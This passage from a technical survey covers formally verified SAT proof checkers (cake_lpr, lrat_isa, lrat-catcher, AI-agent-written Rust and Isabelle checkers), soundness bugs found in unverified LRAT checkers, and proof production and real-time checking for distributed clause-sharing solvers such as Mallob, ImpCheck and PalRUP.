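The two checkers become running programs in different ways. Coq extracts an OCaml program from the formal development, including nearly all of its data structures. Clauses are therefore search trees, which are slower than arrays. ACL2 is a programming language as well as a prover, so it runs the verified functions directly. Its checker keeps the formula in hash tables and the assignment in an object that it can modify in place. On the 225 LRAT files that DRAT-trim had made from CryptoMiniSat's proofs, this made a large difference:

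| | Coq checker | ACL2 checker |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs verified | 161 | 212 |
| Total size of these proofs | 88 GB | 205 GB |
| Processor time | almost 3 weeks | almost 17 hours |
| Average speed | 3 MB per minute | 207 MB per minute |

The Coq checker exceeded its 24-hour limit on 59 proofs. The ACL2 checker took less than two hours on every proof it verified. It rejected 11 proofs as invalid and failed on only two others, running out of memory on one and crashing on the other.

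Lammich's GRATchk, also from 2017, is a program that the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL generates from a verified algorithm. Tan, Heule and Myreen (2023), in *Verified Propagation Redundancy and Compositional UNSAT Checking in CakeML*, compared the complete toolchains on 102 problems from the 2019 SAT Race. On average, DRAT-trim with the ACL2 checker took 3.4 times as long as gratgen with GRATchk, partly because gratgen could use eight threads.

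For all three checkers, the proof covers the checking algorithm but not the whole program. With Coq and Isabelle, an unverified tool generates the source code, and an ordinary compiler translates it. ACL2 needs no such tool, but users must trust its implementation of features such as modifiable objects. All three checkers also rely on unverified code to read the files.

### cake_lpr: a theorem about machine code

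Tan, Heule and Myreen (2021) presented *cake_lpr*, a checker that closes these gaps. It reads LRAT and LPR, the hinted format for PR proofs. They wrote it in CakeML, a programming language whose syntax and meaning are formally defined in the proof assistant HOL4. A HOL4 proof shows that CakeML's compiler produces machine code that behaves as the source program does.

The proof has three steps, each of which brings the description of the checker closer to a real program:

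1. **Rules.** A clause is a set of literals and a formula is a set of clauses. At this level, Tan and colleagues proved that a formula with a valid PR refutation is unsatisfiable. There are no files, numbers or hints yet.
2. **Lists.** The clause "x1 or x2 or not x3" becomes the list 1, 2, −3, and the checker becomes a function that follows the hints and answers yes or no. They proved that whenever the answer is yes, a valid refutation in the sense of step 1 exists. If the answer is no, the formula may still be unsatisfiable.
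3. **Arrays.** The formula becomes an array indexed by clause number, and the current assignment becomes an array of bytes. The program also reads files and prints messages. They proved that it gives the same answers as the function in step 2.

The compiler then runs inside HOL4 and produces the machine code and a proof that links that code to the third step. The final theorem, which Tan and colleagues explain line by line, is therefore about the program file that users run. It assumes that the program runs on an x64 processor in an environment that meets CakeML's standard conditions. Under these assumptions, the program always terminates without crashing, although it may stop if it runs out of memory, and its only effect on the file system is to print text. If it prints `s VERIFIED UNSAT`, then the formula file exists and the formula parsed from it is unsatisfiable.

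This theorem includes the printed message, which matters because users see the message and never the internal result.

The weakest part of cake_lpr is its parser. Tan and colleagues proved that printing a formula in DIMACS format and parsing the output gives back the same formula. This rules out many errors, but it doesn't cover how the parser treats a file that the printer would never produce, such as one with unusual spacing. To check for such errors, users can run cake_lpr on the formula file alone, which prints the formula as parsed.

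Most proof steps are RUP steps, so storing the assignment in a byte array is especially important for speed. The array lets the checker look up each literal of a clause in constant time. The checker also reads the proof through a buffer, one line at a time, and signals failures with exceptions so that successful steps need less bookkeeping.

Checking a RAT or PR step requires a search through the formula, which cake_lpr shortens by recording the lowest-numbered clause in which each literal occurs. When a step introduces a new variable, no earlier clause contains it, so the checker can skip them all. Constant-time lookup also reduces the bound on the total running time for a proof of n lines from O(n² log n) to O(n²).

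CakePB, the verified backend of VeriPB, and the parity checker cake_xlrup are also CakeML programs. *Documentation of VeriPB and CakePB* (Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues, 2026) describes CakePB.

### Dividing a proof among several machines

The 2023 version of cake_lpr can check a large proof in pieces. This needs a short top-level proof that lists clauses to add or delete, without justifications. Let F₀ be the original formula and Fᵢ the formula after i of these steps. Each run of the checker takes a range from i to j and an ordinary LPR proof, and confirms that if Fᵢ has a solution, so does Fⱼ. If the ranges together cover the whole list and the last formula contains the empty clause, F₀ has no solution.

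The method suits problems that a solver has split into cubes. Each line of the top-level proof is then a clause that rules out one cube. A solver often needs only some of a cube's assumptions to refute it, so the clause can be shorter and rule out more assignments. A machine checking a line may also use all earlier lines, even those that other machines haven't checked yet.

Each run prints its range and an MD5 hash of the formula file and the top-level proof. A final run reads these messages and checks that the hashes match and that the ranges leave no gaps. For example, the ranges 0–2, 4–8, 2–4 and 8–12 together cover 0–12.

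Tan and colleagues proved a theorem about the whole collection of runs, which they believe is the first of its kind. The theorem assumes that the user set up each run correctly. The fingerprints catch a mix-up of files, but they can't stop someone from typing in the messages without running the checker.

The method was tested on a case of the Erdős discrepancy problem. The problem is whether, for any given bound, every infinite sequence of +1s and −1s has a sum of terms at positions d, 2d, 3d and so on that goes beyond it. For the bound 2, the top-level proof has 5,226 lines, and the proofs behind those lines add 20 million clauses. Checking sped up almost in proportion to the number of threads up to 32. The gains were smaller with 64 and 128 threads, probably because a few very large pieces took up most of the time.

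### How cake_lpr compares with its predecessors

Although its correctness theorem covers the machine code, cake_lpr was only slightly slower than the ACL2 checker on the 102 problems from the 2019 SAT Race. It took 1.2 times as long on average and was faster on 28 of the problems. These proofs contain few RAT steps, so the test mainly measured file reading, parsing and RUP checking.

The result was clearer for proofs with many RAT steps, which another solver generated in LRAT for mutilated chessboards of up to 100 by 100 squares. The largest proof had about ten million steps. cake_lpr's running time grew roughly in proportion to proof length, and it was much faster than the ACL2 and Coq checkers. It took at most five times as long as lrat-check, an unverified C program.

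Unlike the older checkers, cake_lpr supports PR proofs, which the solver SaDiCaL can find for pigeonhole formulas and similar problems. Adding the hints and checking the resulting LPR proof usually took between 1 and 2.5 times as long as solving. The older checkers can read PR proofs only after a conversion to DRAT and then to LRAT, and this route took 5 to 60 times as long as solving.

### A checker that runs alongside the solver

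All these measurements used proofs stored on disk. Once solvers could write LRAT themselves, a checker could read the proof while the solver was still producing it. In 2024, Lammich built lrat_isa to check proofs this way. It accepts only RUP steps, which make up most of the steps that leading solvers write.

Lammich used Isabelle to verify the checker down to its code in LLVM, the intermediate language of several widely used compilers. He proved that the checking function, given the bytes of the formula file, always terminates and leaves them unchanged, and that if its result isn't zero, the bytes are a valid DIMACS representation of an unsatisfiable formula. The unsatisfiability proof doesn't appear in the theorem. The checker gets it through an external C function, and Lammich assumed only that this function fills a buffer with arbitrary data.

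Lammich defined "a valid DIMACS representation" with a formal grammar that specifies which byte strings represent which formulas, and proved that no string represents two different formulas. A separate proof shows that the parser is correct with respect to this grammar. Lammich regards cake_lpr's parser as unverified by this standard, while Tan and colleagues call their parsing verified. They have proved different things, and the grammar gives the stronger guarantee because it covers every file the checker accepts.

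The proof also showed that a shortcut in the innermost loop is safe. When lrat_isa follows a hint, it checks that all but one of the clause's literals are false, but not whether the remaining literal is already true. Leaving out this second test saves a memory access for each literal. A solver has no reason to list a clause whose remaining literal is already true, but if it did, the checker would only set that literal to true again, which is harmless.

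Lammich spent about 40 hours on C++ prototypes to find out which optimisations mattered and another 200 on the verified version. He tested it on 151 unsatisfiable problems from the 2022 competition, with CaDiCaL as the solver. Solving and checking together took on average 10 percent longer than solving alone, and the checker used 6 percent as much processor time as the solver. With cake_lpr as the checker, the whole process took 43 percent longer. cake_lpr also failed on 13 problems, running out of memory on six and failing to parse a file on another six.

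Lammich also ran several checkers on stored proofs:

| Checker | Formally verified | Problems checked | Total time relative to lrat_isa | Average memory relative to lrat_isa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lrat_isa | yes | 151 | 1 | 1 |
| lrat-trim | no | 151 | 1.2 | 0.96 |
| lrat-check | no | 150 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| GRATchk | yes | 147 | 9.2 | 80 |
| cake_lpr | yes | 138 | 17 | 208 |
| ACL2 checker | yes | 57 | 105 | 158 |

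The memory figures for the last three partly reflect the 16 GB limit he set, since such programs tend to fill the available memory before freeing any. He stopped the ACL2 checker after 14.5 hours. Its poor result is surprising, because Tan and colleagues had found it slightly faster than cake_lpr. The checker's version or the underlying Lisp system may explain the difference.

More importantly, a verified checker was slightly faster than lrat-trim, a heavily optimised unverified checker. Verification therefore need not make a checker slow, and the earlier verified checkers were evidently slow because of their data structures and programming languages.

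### Importing proofs into Lean

A mathematician who wants to use a result in a larger formal proof can do little with a message such as `s VERIFIED UNSAT`. *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (Szeider, 2026) presents lrat-catcher, a tool that turns an LRAT proof into a theorem in the proof assistant Lean. Other Lean proofs can then refer to this theorem by name.

Lean's standard distribution includes a verified LRAT checker, which lrat-catcher runs as compiled code. Lean then records an axiom that this particular run returned "true". Together with the checker's soundness theorem, the axiom implies that the formula is unsatisfiable. Having Lean's kernel repeat every step would be simpler, but an existing command that does this ran out of memory on a 63 MB proof.

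The tool can read the proof from the solver in blocks and discard each block after checking it. Szeider proved that the result holds for every sequence of blocks, so damaged or malicious data can only make the check fail. Users have to trust only 171 lines of new code, which read the incoming bytes. In 13 tests with deliberately damaged proofs or saved data, Lean never produced a theorem.

Szeider compared processor time on two proofs of bounds for Ramsey numbers:

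| Checker | Result | 276 MB proof | 58.7 GB proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| lrat-catcher | theorem | 13.1 s | 3,110 s |
| cake_lpr | message | 8.3 s | 2,560 s |
| lrat_isa | message | 0.7 s | |
| lrat-check (unverified) | message | 2.8 s | 631 s |

lrat_isa reads a more compact binary file. With the same file, lrat-catcher took 10.8 seconds, or about 15 times as long.

Memory use normally grows with the length of the proof because deleted clauses leave gaps in the checker's array. The checker can remove these gaps periodically. On a 491 GB proof, this reduced peak memory use from 23 GB to 3.7 GB but increased processor time by 45 percent.

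Because the result is a theorem, a user can also write the translation into clauses in Lean and prove it correct, so that the final theorem is about the original question and doesn't mention clauses. The largest of Szeider's five examples concerns colouring the numbers from 1 to 312 red and blue. Every such colouring has three evenly spaced red numbers or 18 evenly spaced blue ones, and 312 is the smallest number for which this holds. The solver produced 25.9 TB of proofs, none of which had to be stored. Importing them took 1,087 hours of processor time, compared with 4,045 for solving.

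A still larger test concerned the theorem that any 30 points in the plane, with no three on a line, include six that form a convex hexagon with no other point inside. In an earlier formalisation, the solvers sent their proofs to cake_lpr, and the result entered Lean as an axiom. Szeider solved the problem again and checked all 174 TB of proofs without a failure, but does not claim to have proved the theorem, because every axiom in that run used the same name for the incoming data. Together, the axioms required one stream to contain different proofs, which is impossible, and anything can be proved from contradictory axioms. Later versions of the tool use a separate name for each import, but repairing this result would mean solving the whole problem again.

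### Checkers written by AI agents

Philipp had AI agents write two verified LRAT checkers, along with checkers for other kinds of solvers. Nearly all the agents were instances of Claude Opus 5.5. The agents wrote all the code, definitions and proofs, and no person read the code or the proofs. A person reviewed only the specifications, which define what each checker must guarantee.

The first checker comes from an Isabelle proof and serves as a reference. The second is a Rust program written for speed. The agents verified it with Verus, which translates a Rust program and its specification into logical queries and passes them to the solver z3. They proved that if the Rust checker accepts, the bytes of the input file parse to an unsatisfiable formula. The parser is also verified.

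Much of the speed comes from checking lemmas in parallel. Each RUP lemma lists the earlier clauses it needs, so several threads can check different lemmas at once, even before those earlier clauses have been checked. The agents proved that if all the checks succeed, the formula is unsatisfiable. For proofs with RAT steps or irregular clause numbers, the checker checks the lemmas one at a time.

Philipp measured it on 65 proofs of 10 MB to 4.6 GB. With one thread, it was as fast as lrat-trim, and with eight threads it took 38 percent of lrat-trim's time. It was about 12 times faster than lrat-check and, on the 29 proofs of up to 150 MB, about eight times faster than cake_lpr. The laptop was running other programs during these tests, so the ratios are approximate. Philipp didn't test lrat_isa, which would have been the closest competitor because Lammich found it slightly faster than lrat-trim.

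cake_lpr and the Rust checker also differ in what users must trust. cake_lpr's theorem holds for its machine code, while users of the Rust checker must trust the Rust compiler and trust that the checker's specification matches the Isabelle one. The agents copied the definitions line by line, and reviews and tests support the match, but there is no proof of it.

The project is meant to remove the need to trust solvers, so Philipp extended z3 to write certificates for its answers. Verifying the Rust LRAT checker took 195 z3 queries, and verified checkers accepted the certificates for all of them. One of these checkers comes directly from Isabelle, so the argument isn't circular.

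An early version of the soundness theorem covered the checker's internal result but not the message it printed. The agents found this gap by making small deliberate changes to the code to test whether verification would fail. One change swapped the calls that end the program after success and after failure. The altered checker still passed verification, but it printed "verified" for every proof it rejected. The agents then extended the proof to show that the program can reach the "verified" exit only if the formula is unsatisfiable. The few lines that print the message are still trusted without proof.

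### Satisfiable formulas with accepted "proofs"

Philipp also ran the verified checkers and several unverified ones on many unusual or damaged inputs and looked for disagreements. Three widely used unverified checkers accepted refutations of satisfiable formulas.

**lrat-check**, which comes with DRAT-trim, accepts the empty clause without a valid derivation. The smallest example is this formula, which is true whenever x2 is:

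```
p cnf 2 2
1 2 0
-1 2 0
```

The supposed proof is the single line `3 0 0`, which adds the empty clause as number 3 and gives no hints. A correct checker rejects the line because the empty hint list doesn't lead to a conflict. Philipp's tests produced 229 cases of this kind. The defect had reappeared after an earlier fix, and someone had already reported it and proposed a correction.

**lrat-trim** 0.2.0 can be misled by an original clause that contains both a variable and its negation:

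```
p cnf 1 2
1 -1 0
-1 0
```

Making x1 false satisfies both clauses. The proof `3 0 1 2 0` derives the empty clause from clauses 1 and 2. Clause 1 is always true, so nothing follows from it, but lrat-trim treats it as if it forced x1 to be true, which makes clause 2 appear false.

**DRAT-trim** misreads numbers that start with a zero:

```
p cnf 10 2
8 0
-010 0
```

Read in decimal, the formula requires x8 to be true and x10 to be false. DRAT-trim reads `010` as an octal number, as C programs often do, and octal 10 is 8. It therefore finds the clauses "x8" and "not x8" and accepts the one-line proof `0`. Philipp's checkers read the second clause as "not x10" and reject the proof. Lammich's grammar doesn't allow leading zeros, so lrat_isa would reject the file.

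The defect in lrat-check is the most worrying, because a faulty solver could easily log the empty clause with bad hints, and checkers exist to catch such errors. The other two defects need odd formula files, which solvers and translation programs rarely produce. In the usual process, where a verified checker reads DRAT-trim's LRAT output, the octal error alone would not be enough to get a wrong result accepted. The verified checker reads the formula separately and would have to make the same mistake.

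Philipp reported the defects in DRAT-trim and lrat-trim on 18 November 2026. The maintainer of lrat-trim confirmed the problem, which is no longer present in the development version. DRAT-trim's maintainers had not replied by 21 November.

Another error got past a verified checker. Sundance, a new SMT solver for program verification that writes proofs, ignores the `push` and `pop` commands that mark the start and end of temporary assumptions. In Philipp's example, the input assumes x = 1 for a whole number x between a `push` and a `pop`, then assumes x = 2 and asks for a solution. The first assumption no longer applies by then, so x = 2 is a solution, but Sundance tries to satisfy both equations and answers "unsatisfiable". Philipp's verified LRAT checker correctly accepts the proof because the clauses it received are contradictory, even though they don't represent the user's problem. To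 prevent this, a checker has to read the original input itself and compare it with the proof's assumptions, as Philipp's SMT checkers do. Sundance's maintainers plan to correct the error.

### Where the trust goes

It is fair to object that verification only moves trust from one program to others. The following table shows where it goes. In every case, users also have to trust the operating system and the hardware:

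| Checker | Proof system | Reading the formula | Producing and running the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coq checker | Coq | unverified parser | extraction to OCaml, OCaml compiler |
| ACL2 checker | ACL2 | unverified parser | ACL2's own execution |
| GRATchk | Isabelle | unverified parser | code generator, compiler |
| cake_lpr | HOL4 | parser proved to reverse the printer | models of the processor and of system calls |
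| lrat_isa | Isabelle | parser proved correct for a grammar | LLVM compiler, small C program |
| lrat-catcher | Lean | short parser, which a verified translation makes harmless | Lean's compiler and runtime, code that reads the stream |
| Philipp's reference checker | Isabelle | unverified parser | code generator, compiler, code that prints the result |
| Philipp's Rust checker | Verus | parser proved correct for a grammar | Rust compiler and library, input and output code |

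Formal verification removes the need to trust the checker's own logic: how it follows hints, whether it searches for every clause a RAT step requires, and whether its counters can overflow. The defects in lrat-check and lrat-trim were both in this logic.

Verifying a checker shifts some of the trust from its code to a specification that a person can read. Philipp's Isabelle specification for LRAT has 26 lines, compared with 7,677 lines of Rust in the fast checker. Most of the remaining trust shifts to proof assistants and compilers, which are far larger than a checker, but many people use them for other work and would notice errors. To matter here, an error would also have to make the checker accept a proof it should reject.

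This argument is weaker for newer tools. Philipp knows of three soundness bugs in the version of Verus he used, each of which lets an ordinary program pass verification with a false specification. The checkers don't use the affected features, and a second checker that doesn't depend on Verus gives users further protection.

Some evidence from compilers suggests that moving trust in this way reduces errors. *The HACMS program* describes how John Regehr tested C compilers with his tool Csmith, which generates random programs. In 2011, he reported 325 bugs, including some in CompCert, which has a formal proof of correctness. The paper notes that CompCert's bugs were in the unverified front end and the hardware model, both of which the proof had assumed to be correct. Even after about six years of processor time, the verified middle part showed none of the bugs that Regehr's team found in every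 other compiler they tested.

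## LRAT written by the solver, on one core and on thousands, 2023–2026

Until 2023, a separate program had to find most of the hints in an LRAT proof after the solver had finished. Pollitt and colleagues then extended CaDiCaL to write complete LRAT proofs itself, with all its inprocessing switched on. This made the solver only 5 percent slower than when it wrote DRAT, although the format's developers had expected that writing the hints would take a solver a lot of time and memory. CaDiCaL uses no RAT steps, so these are LRUP proofs.

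### Collecting hints during the search

Most hints cost almost nothing, because the solver already visits the right clauses when it analyses a conflict. In the first conflict of the eight-clause example, the solver resolved clause 4 with clause 5 and then with clause 2 to learn `-1 -2`. A checker propagates in the opposite direction, so the solver writes the same three numbers in reverse:

`9 -1 -2 0 2 5 4 0`

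Shortening a learned clause takes more work. When the solver drops a literal because the remaining ones make it redundant, the checker no longer assumes that the literal is false and has to derive this first. The solver therefore looks up the clause that forced the literal to be false, and any clauses that one depended on, and puts their numbers before the other hints. The older FRAT version of CaDiCaL found its hints only after the clause was finished, by repeating much of the conflict analysis.

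The most awkward inprocessing technique was equivalent literal substitution. If a formula contains (¬a ∨ b), (¬b ∨ c) and (¬c ∨ a), then a, b and c must all have the same value, and the solver can replace b and c with a everywhere. In DRAT, the solver just logs the changed clauses and deletes the old ones, but in LRAT every changed clause also needs its own hints. When (b ∨ d) becomes (a ∨ d), for example, the checker assumes that a and d are false. It then uses (¬c ∨ a) to make c false, (¬b ∨ c) to make b false, and finally the old clause (b ∨ d), which is now false. Longer cycles can need longer lists of hints. Pollitt and colleagues considered choosing a different literal to stand for each group, which might have shortened the proofs, but decided not to change how the solver behaves.

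CaDiCaL's developers wanted the solver to search in exactly the same way with and without a proof. LRAT proofs need a number for each clause, and CaDiCaL decides when to clean up memory partly by counting the bytes its clauses take up. Storing the numbers only when writing a proof could therefore change the search. The new version stores them even when it writes no proof, which slows it down by 0.3 percent.

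The work took about two months, of which adding the hints took only two weeks. Pollitt and colleagues had first built an LRAT checker into the solver to test each lemma immediately, so they could see which step had gone wrong. They then fuzzed the solver with this checker switched on. When they ran the solver on the 2022 competition problems, they found no further errors in the proofs, apart from files that one computer had corrupted while writing too many at once.

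Certifying an answer with FRAT or DRAT more than doubled the total time on average. On the same problems, logging, trimming and checking an LRAT proof added only 30 percent to the solving time, so checking was faster than solving, even with the verified checker cake_lpr at the end. Lammich's later checker, which reads the proof as a stream, adds very little computation to CaDiCaL's own.

Pollitt and colleagues wrote **lrat-trim** to shorten these proofs. It starts from the empty clause, follows the hints backward and keeps only the lemmas it reaches. Trimming needs neither the original formula nor the literals of any clause. It often makes proofs two to three times smaller. For one family of Sudoku problems it removed 99 percent, but some other proofs kept 80 percent or more of their clauses. lrat-trim can also check proofs. By default, it trims first and checks only what is left, which requires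 holding the whole proof in memory. It can instead check every lemma as it reads the file, which takes longer but needs no more memory than solving did. lrat-trim is unverified, and Philipp found a soundness defect in one release, but a verified checker that reads the trimmed proof would catch such an error.

### Parallel solvers and shared clauses

A parallel solver can divide a formula into cubes, as Heule and colleagues did for the Pythagorean triples problem. Each cube has its own proof, and the proofs are easy to combine, but people often have to design a good division by hand. Running many solvers on the same formula and having them exchange their most useful learned clauses works better for problems in general. Mallob, developed at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, does this on large clusters. *Producing Proofs of Unsatisfiability with Distributed Clause-Sharing SAT Solvers* (Michaelson,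 Schreiber and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mallob with about 3,000 cores is 40 to 400 times as fast as the best single-core solvers, depending on the problem's difficulty.

Sharing clauses makes proofs much harder to produce, because no single solver's log is a valid proof. The solver that derives the empty clause may have used a clause from a second solver, which derived it using clauses from a third and a fourth.

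In 2014, Heule, Manthey and Philipp had all threads of a parallel solver write to one DRAT file. The proof could delete a clause only after every solver had deleted it, so the checker had to search through a huge number of clauses, and most of the proofs were too large to check. Michaelson and colleagues estimated how this approach would perform with a modern solver on 64 threads. DRAT checking finished for 81 of 139 proofs and took about ten times as long as solving. With LRAT, they could check all 139, and merging and checking took about twice as long as solving.

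Because clauses are numbered, a hint can refer to a clause in another solver's log, as long as each number is unique across all the solvers. If there are p solvers and the formula has o clauses, solver i gives its lemmas the numbers o + i, o + i + p, o + i + 2p and so on. A lemma's number therefore shows which solver it came from.

The solvers must also use only RUP steps. Every solver can use a RUP clause because it follows from the formula. A RAT clause might not follow from the formula, and two solvers can add RAT clauses that contradict each other, such as `1` and `-1` in the eight-clause example without clause 3. If they exchanged these clauses, they would refute a satisfiable formula.

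### Merging the logs into one proof

Suppose solvers A and B work on the eight-clause formula together. A uses the numbers 9, 11, 13 and so on, and B uses 10, 12, 14 and so on. A derives two lemmas:

```
9 2 4 0 7 6 1 0
11 2 0 9 3 1 5 0
```

B imports clause 11 from A and finishes the refutation:

```
10 -1 -2 0 2 5 4 0
12 1 3 0 6 8 3 0
14 0 11 10 8 6 4 0
```

B's log is not a proof on its own, because its last line uses clause 11, which the log does not derive. But sorting all the lines by number gives a valid LRAT proof. Working backward from clause 14 shows that nothing depends on clause 12, so the merged proof can leave it out. It can also delete clause 9 after line 11, the last line that uses it.

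With more than a thousand solvers, the logs are too large to merge before trimming, so Michaelson and colleagues trim them where they are. Mallob's solvers exchange clauses at regular intervals, so a lemma can use another solver's clause only if that clause comes from an earlier interval. Each process reads its own logs backward, one interval at a time, and keeps the lemmas that the empty clause depends on. Before moving on, it sends the numbers of any imported clauses it needs to the processes that derived them, which then keep those clauses too. At the end, the processes merge what they have kept into a single file.

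Michaelson and colleagues first presented the method in 2023, using a version of CaDiCaL that could write hints for only some of its techniques. This gave Pollitt and colleagues a reason to add full LRAT support, and Mallob then switched to their version. In the later experiments, one thread in 38 writes no proof and only looks for satisfying assignments. These threads found the first solution to 21 problems. If one reports "unsatisfiable", Mallob ignores it and waits for a solver that has a proof.

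The method worked well on a single machine but less well on 20:

| | 76 cores | 1,520 cores |
|---|---|---|
| Time to assemble the proof, relative to solving | 0.44 | 1.1 |
| Time to check the proof, relative to solving | 0.37 | 1.7 |
| Average size of the merged proof | 2.8 GB | 11.6 GB |
| Speedup over a single-core solver, including proofs | 11.5 | 15.5 |

Trimming was essential. On 1,520 cores, the solvers' logs had on average 36 times as many lemmas as the merged proof. But one process still has to write the merged file and one core has to check it, so 20 times as many cores made the whole process only about a third faster. (The speedups assume that checking the single-core solver's proof takes as long as solving.)

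The checker can also run out of memory, because it may need clauses that the solvers had spread over many machines. Checking the largest merged proof, at 234 GB, exhausted a computer with 256 GB of memory after 1.6 hours. Michaelson and colleagues suspect that this proof lacked some deletions, because their program saves memory by keeping only an approximate record of the clauses it has seen, and this record becomes unreliable for very large proofs.

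### Checking while the solvers run

Schreiber's *Trusted Scalable SAT Solving with On-The-Fly LRAT Checking* (2024) avoids this bottleneck by not writing a proof file. In his system, ImpCheck, each solver thread sends every lemma and its hints to its own checker, a separate program, as soon as it derives them. Nothing has to be merged, and the result is ready almost as soon as solving ends.

A checker can't check the derivation of a clause from another solver, because it doesn't have the clauses that solver used. The other solver's checker has already approved the clause, but Mallob then passes it between threads, processes and computers, and a bug in any of the code that does this could turn a correct clause into a wrong one.

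ImpCheck therefore attaches a fingerprint to each shared clause. A fingerprint is a 128-bit number computed from the clause's number, its literals, a fingerprint of the whole formula and a secret key. Only the checkers and two other small programs have the key. The process works as follows:

1. One of the small programs reads the formula and computes its fingerprint. Every checker recomputes it to confirm that it has received the same formula.
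2. When a solver wants to share a lemma, its checker tests the lemma and, if the test succeeds, returns a fingerprint.
3. The clause travels to other solvers with its fingerprint. Each receiving solver passes both to its own checker, which recomputes the fingerprint. If it matches, the checker adds the clause without looking at the derivation.
4. When a checker has confirmed the empty clause, it issues a special fingerprint that stands for "unsatisfiable". The other small program can verify this at the end.

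Circular reasoning can't occur, because a checker issues a fingerprint for a clause only after testing it using clauses it already had. A wrong fingerprint stops the run, so a corrupted clause would have to match on the first attempt, which has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁸. Schreiber estimates that a memory fault is far more likely to make a checker give a wrong answer.

The trusted programs have about 1,000 lines of C. To rely on an "unsatisfiable" answer, a user no longer has to trust CaDiCaL (about 40,000 lines), Mallob (60,000) or the communication library Open MPI (more than 300,000).

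Schreiber tested ImpCheck on up to 2,432 cores. At every scale, it added a median of 37 to 42 percent to the running time of Mallob without checking. Merging and checking a proof instead added 233 percent on 76 cores and, by his estimate, 657 percent on 1,216. ImpCheck's checkers were idle almost 90 percent of the time. Their main drawback is memory use, which rose by about 60 percent on 2,432 cores because each checker stores its own copy of the clauses.

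**ImpCake** is a formally verified version of real-time checking. SAtRes' *FMCAD'26* (2026) describes it as the first of its kind for solvers that share clauses. Tan and Myreen, who also developed cake_lpr, wrote it with Schreiber and Åman Pohjola. The trusted programs are written in CakeML, and a soundness theorem covers an abstract model of how the solvers and checkers interact. ImpCake takes less than 20 percent longer than unverified real-time checking, which makes verification practical for solvers that had no workable way to justify their answers before 2023.

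### A series of related questions

Many programs call a SAT solver repeatedly on a growing formula, and each call can include temporary assumptions. A program verifier, for example, may check for errors within ten steps of execution, then add clauses for the eleventh step and call the solver again. This is called incremental solving, and it saves time because the solver keeps the clauses it has learned. An ordinary LRAT proof covers only one formula and one answer.

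*Certifying Incremental SAT Solving* (Fazekas, Pollitt et al., 2024) introduced a proof format for such sessions. The version with hints, LIDRUP, records when the user adds clauses, the assumptions in each query and the solver's answers, with LRUP steps in between. If the answer is "unsatisfiable", the proof includes the assumptions responsible and a clause that rules out their combination.

Schreiber, Fleury and colleagues extended ImpCheck to these sessions in *Real-time Proof Checking for Distributed Incremental SAT Solving* (2026). One solver may now have loaded clauses that another has not, so sharing learned clauses can produce wrong answers. Suppose the formula starts with (a ∨ b) and (a ∨ ¬b), and the user then adds ¬a. A solver that has all three clauses can learn both b and ¬b. If it sent them to a solver that had only the first two clauses, that solver would report "unsatisfiable"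 for a formula with solutions. Each fingerprint therefore depends on the formula as it was when the solver learned the clause. A checker accepts the clause only if it has loaded at least that much of the formula.

On 1,216 cores, the median extra time for incremental problems was under 33 percent. It was higher for problems from checking C programs, where the verifier made more than 2,600 queries on average, nearly all of them trivial. The solver has to wait for its checker before each answer, so the short delays add up. With checking, Mallob solved 371 of these 415 problems, compared with 397 without. On ordinary competition problems, the new version had lower overhead than the original ImpCheck, with an average of 25 percent extra time. It also stores clauses in compressed form, which reduced the extra memory from 45 to 32 percent.

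The checkers were useful during development too. Schreiber and colleagues report that they revealed several bugs in early versions of Mallob's incremental proof support.

### Many proof files, checked in parallel

PalRUP keeps a lasting proof without merging it into one file. In *A Natively Parallel Proof Framework for Clause-Sharing SAT Solving*, Götz, Dörr and Schreiber (2026) define a PalRUP proof as a set of files called fragments, one for each solver thread. A fragment contains LRUP additions and deletions, and import lines that give the number and literals of a clause from another solver. In the example with solvers A and B, B's fragment would have an import line for clause 11, `2`, before the line that uses it.

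Each fragment has its own checking process, and the processes go through three stages:

1. **Local checking.** Each process checks its fragment like an ordinary LRUP proof but accepts imported clauses without a test. It writes these imports to a separate list.
2. **Redistribution.** The processes send each imported clause to the one responsible for the solver that should have derived it. Here, clause 11 goes to A's process.
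3. **Confirmation.** Each process reads its fragment again and confirms that it contains every clause it has received, with the same number and literals.

The formula is unsatisfiable if all the processes succeed and at least one fragment contains the empty clause.

These checks alone would allow circular reasoning. Suppose A imports the clause `1` as number 10 and uses it to derive `1` as number 11, while B imports number 11 and uses it to derive number 10. Each derivation is correct given the import, and each imported clause does appear in the other fragment. But nobody has derived `1` from the formula. PalRUP prevents this with four conditions on clause numbers:

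- Learned and imported clauses have higher numbers than all the original clauses.
- With p fragments numbered from 0, every clause derived in fragment i has a number that leaves the remainder i when divided by p.
- The numbers of the derived clauses increase from the start of a fragment to the end.
- Every hint is lower than the number of the clause it supports.

The last condition rules out the circle, because clause 10 can't use clause 11 as a hint. The second and third ensure that no two derivations in the whole proof have the same number, so an import can't refer to two different clauses. The derived clause with the lowest number can depend only on original clauses, so it follows from the formula. Each later one depends only on original clauses and derived clauses with lower numbers, so by induction all of them follow from the formula, including the empty clause.

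The code that writes the proof meets these conditions by giving each new lemma the next number that is high enough and has the right remainder, so solvers don't need to change their own numbering.

Götz and colleagues arrange the processes in a square grid to send clauses between them. Each clause travels along its sender's row to the destination's column, then along that column to the destination. For 3,072 solvers, this takes about 350,000 messages, each of them a file, whereas sending clauses directly from every process to every other would take more than nine million. The processes also remove duplicates along the way, since many solvers import the same clauses.

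They tested PalRUP on the 400 problems from the 2025 competition, with a limit of 300 seconds each for solving and checking:

| | 48 cores | 768 cores | 3,072 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems refuted | 136 | 155 | 154 |
| Median size of all fragments together | 3.4 GiB | 33 GiB | 128 GiB |
| Largest proof | 54 GiB | 797 GiB | 2,011 GiB |
| Average checking time, relative to solving, for problems that took over 60 s to solve | 11% | 29% | 48% |

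The largest proof, at two terabytes, was for a graph-colouring formula with only 273 variables. Solving the formula took 258 seconds and checking the proof took 127. Small merged proofs were faster to check, but PalRUP scaled much better on problems that took more than about ten seconds to solve.

Going from 768 to 3,072 cores barely improved solving performance. Götz and colleagues don't know whether this was due to the problems, the solver's configuration or the load from thousands of threads writing to a shared file system, because they didn't run the solver without proofs at the largest scale. Redistribution also took a growing share of the checking time.

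Three short C programs do the checking. Nobody has formally verified them yet, but each runs on a single core and communicates only through files, which should make them easier to verify. Götz and colleagues plan to verify them using the same techniques as ImpCake.

### Is it worth keeping the proof?

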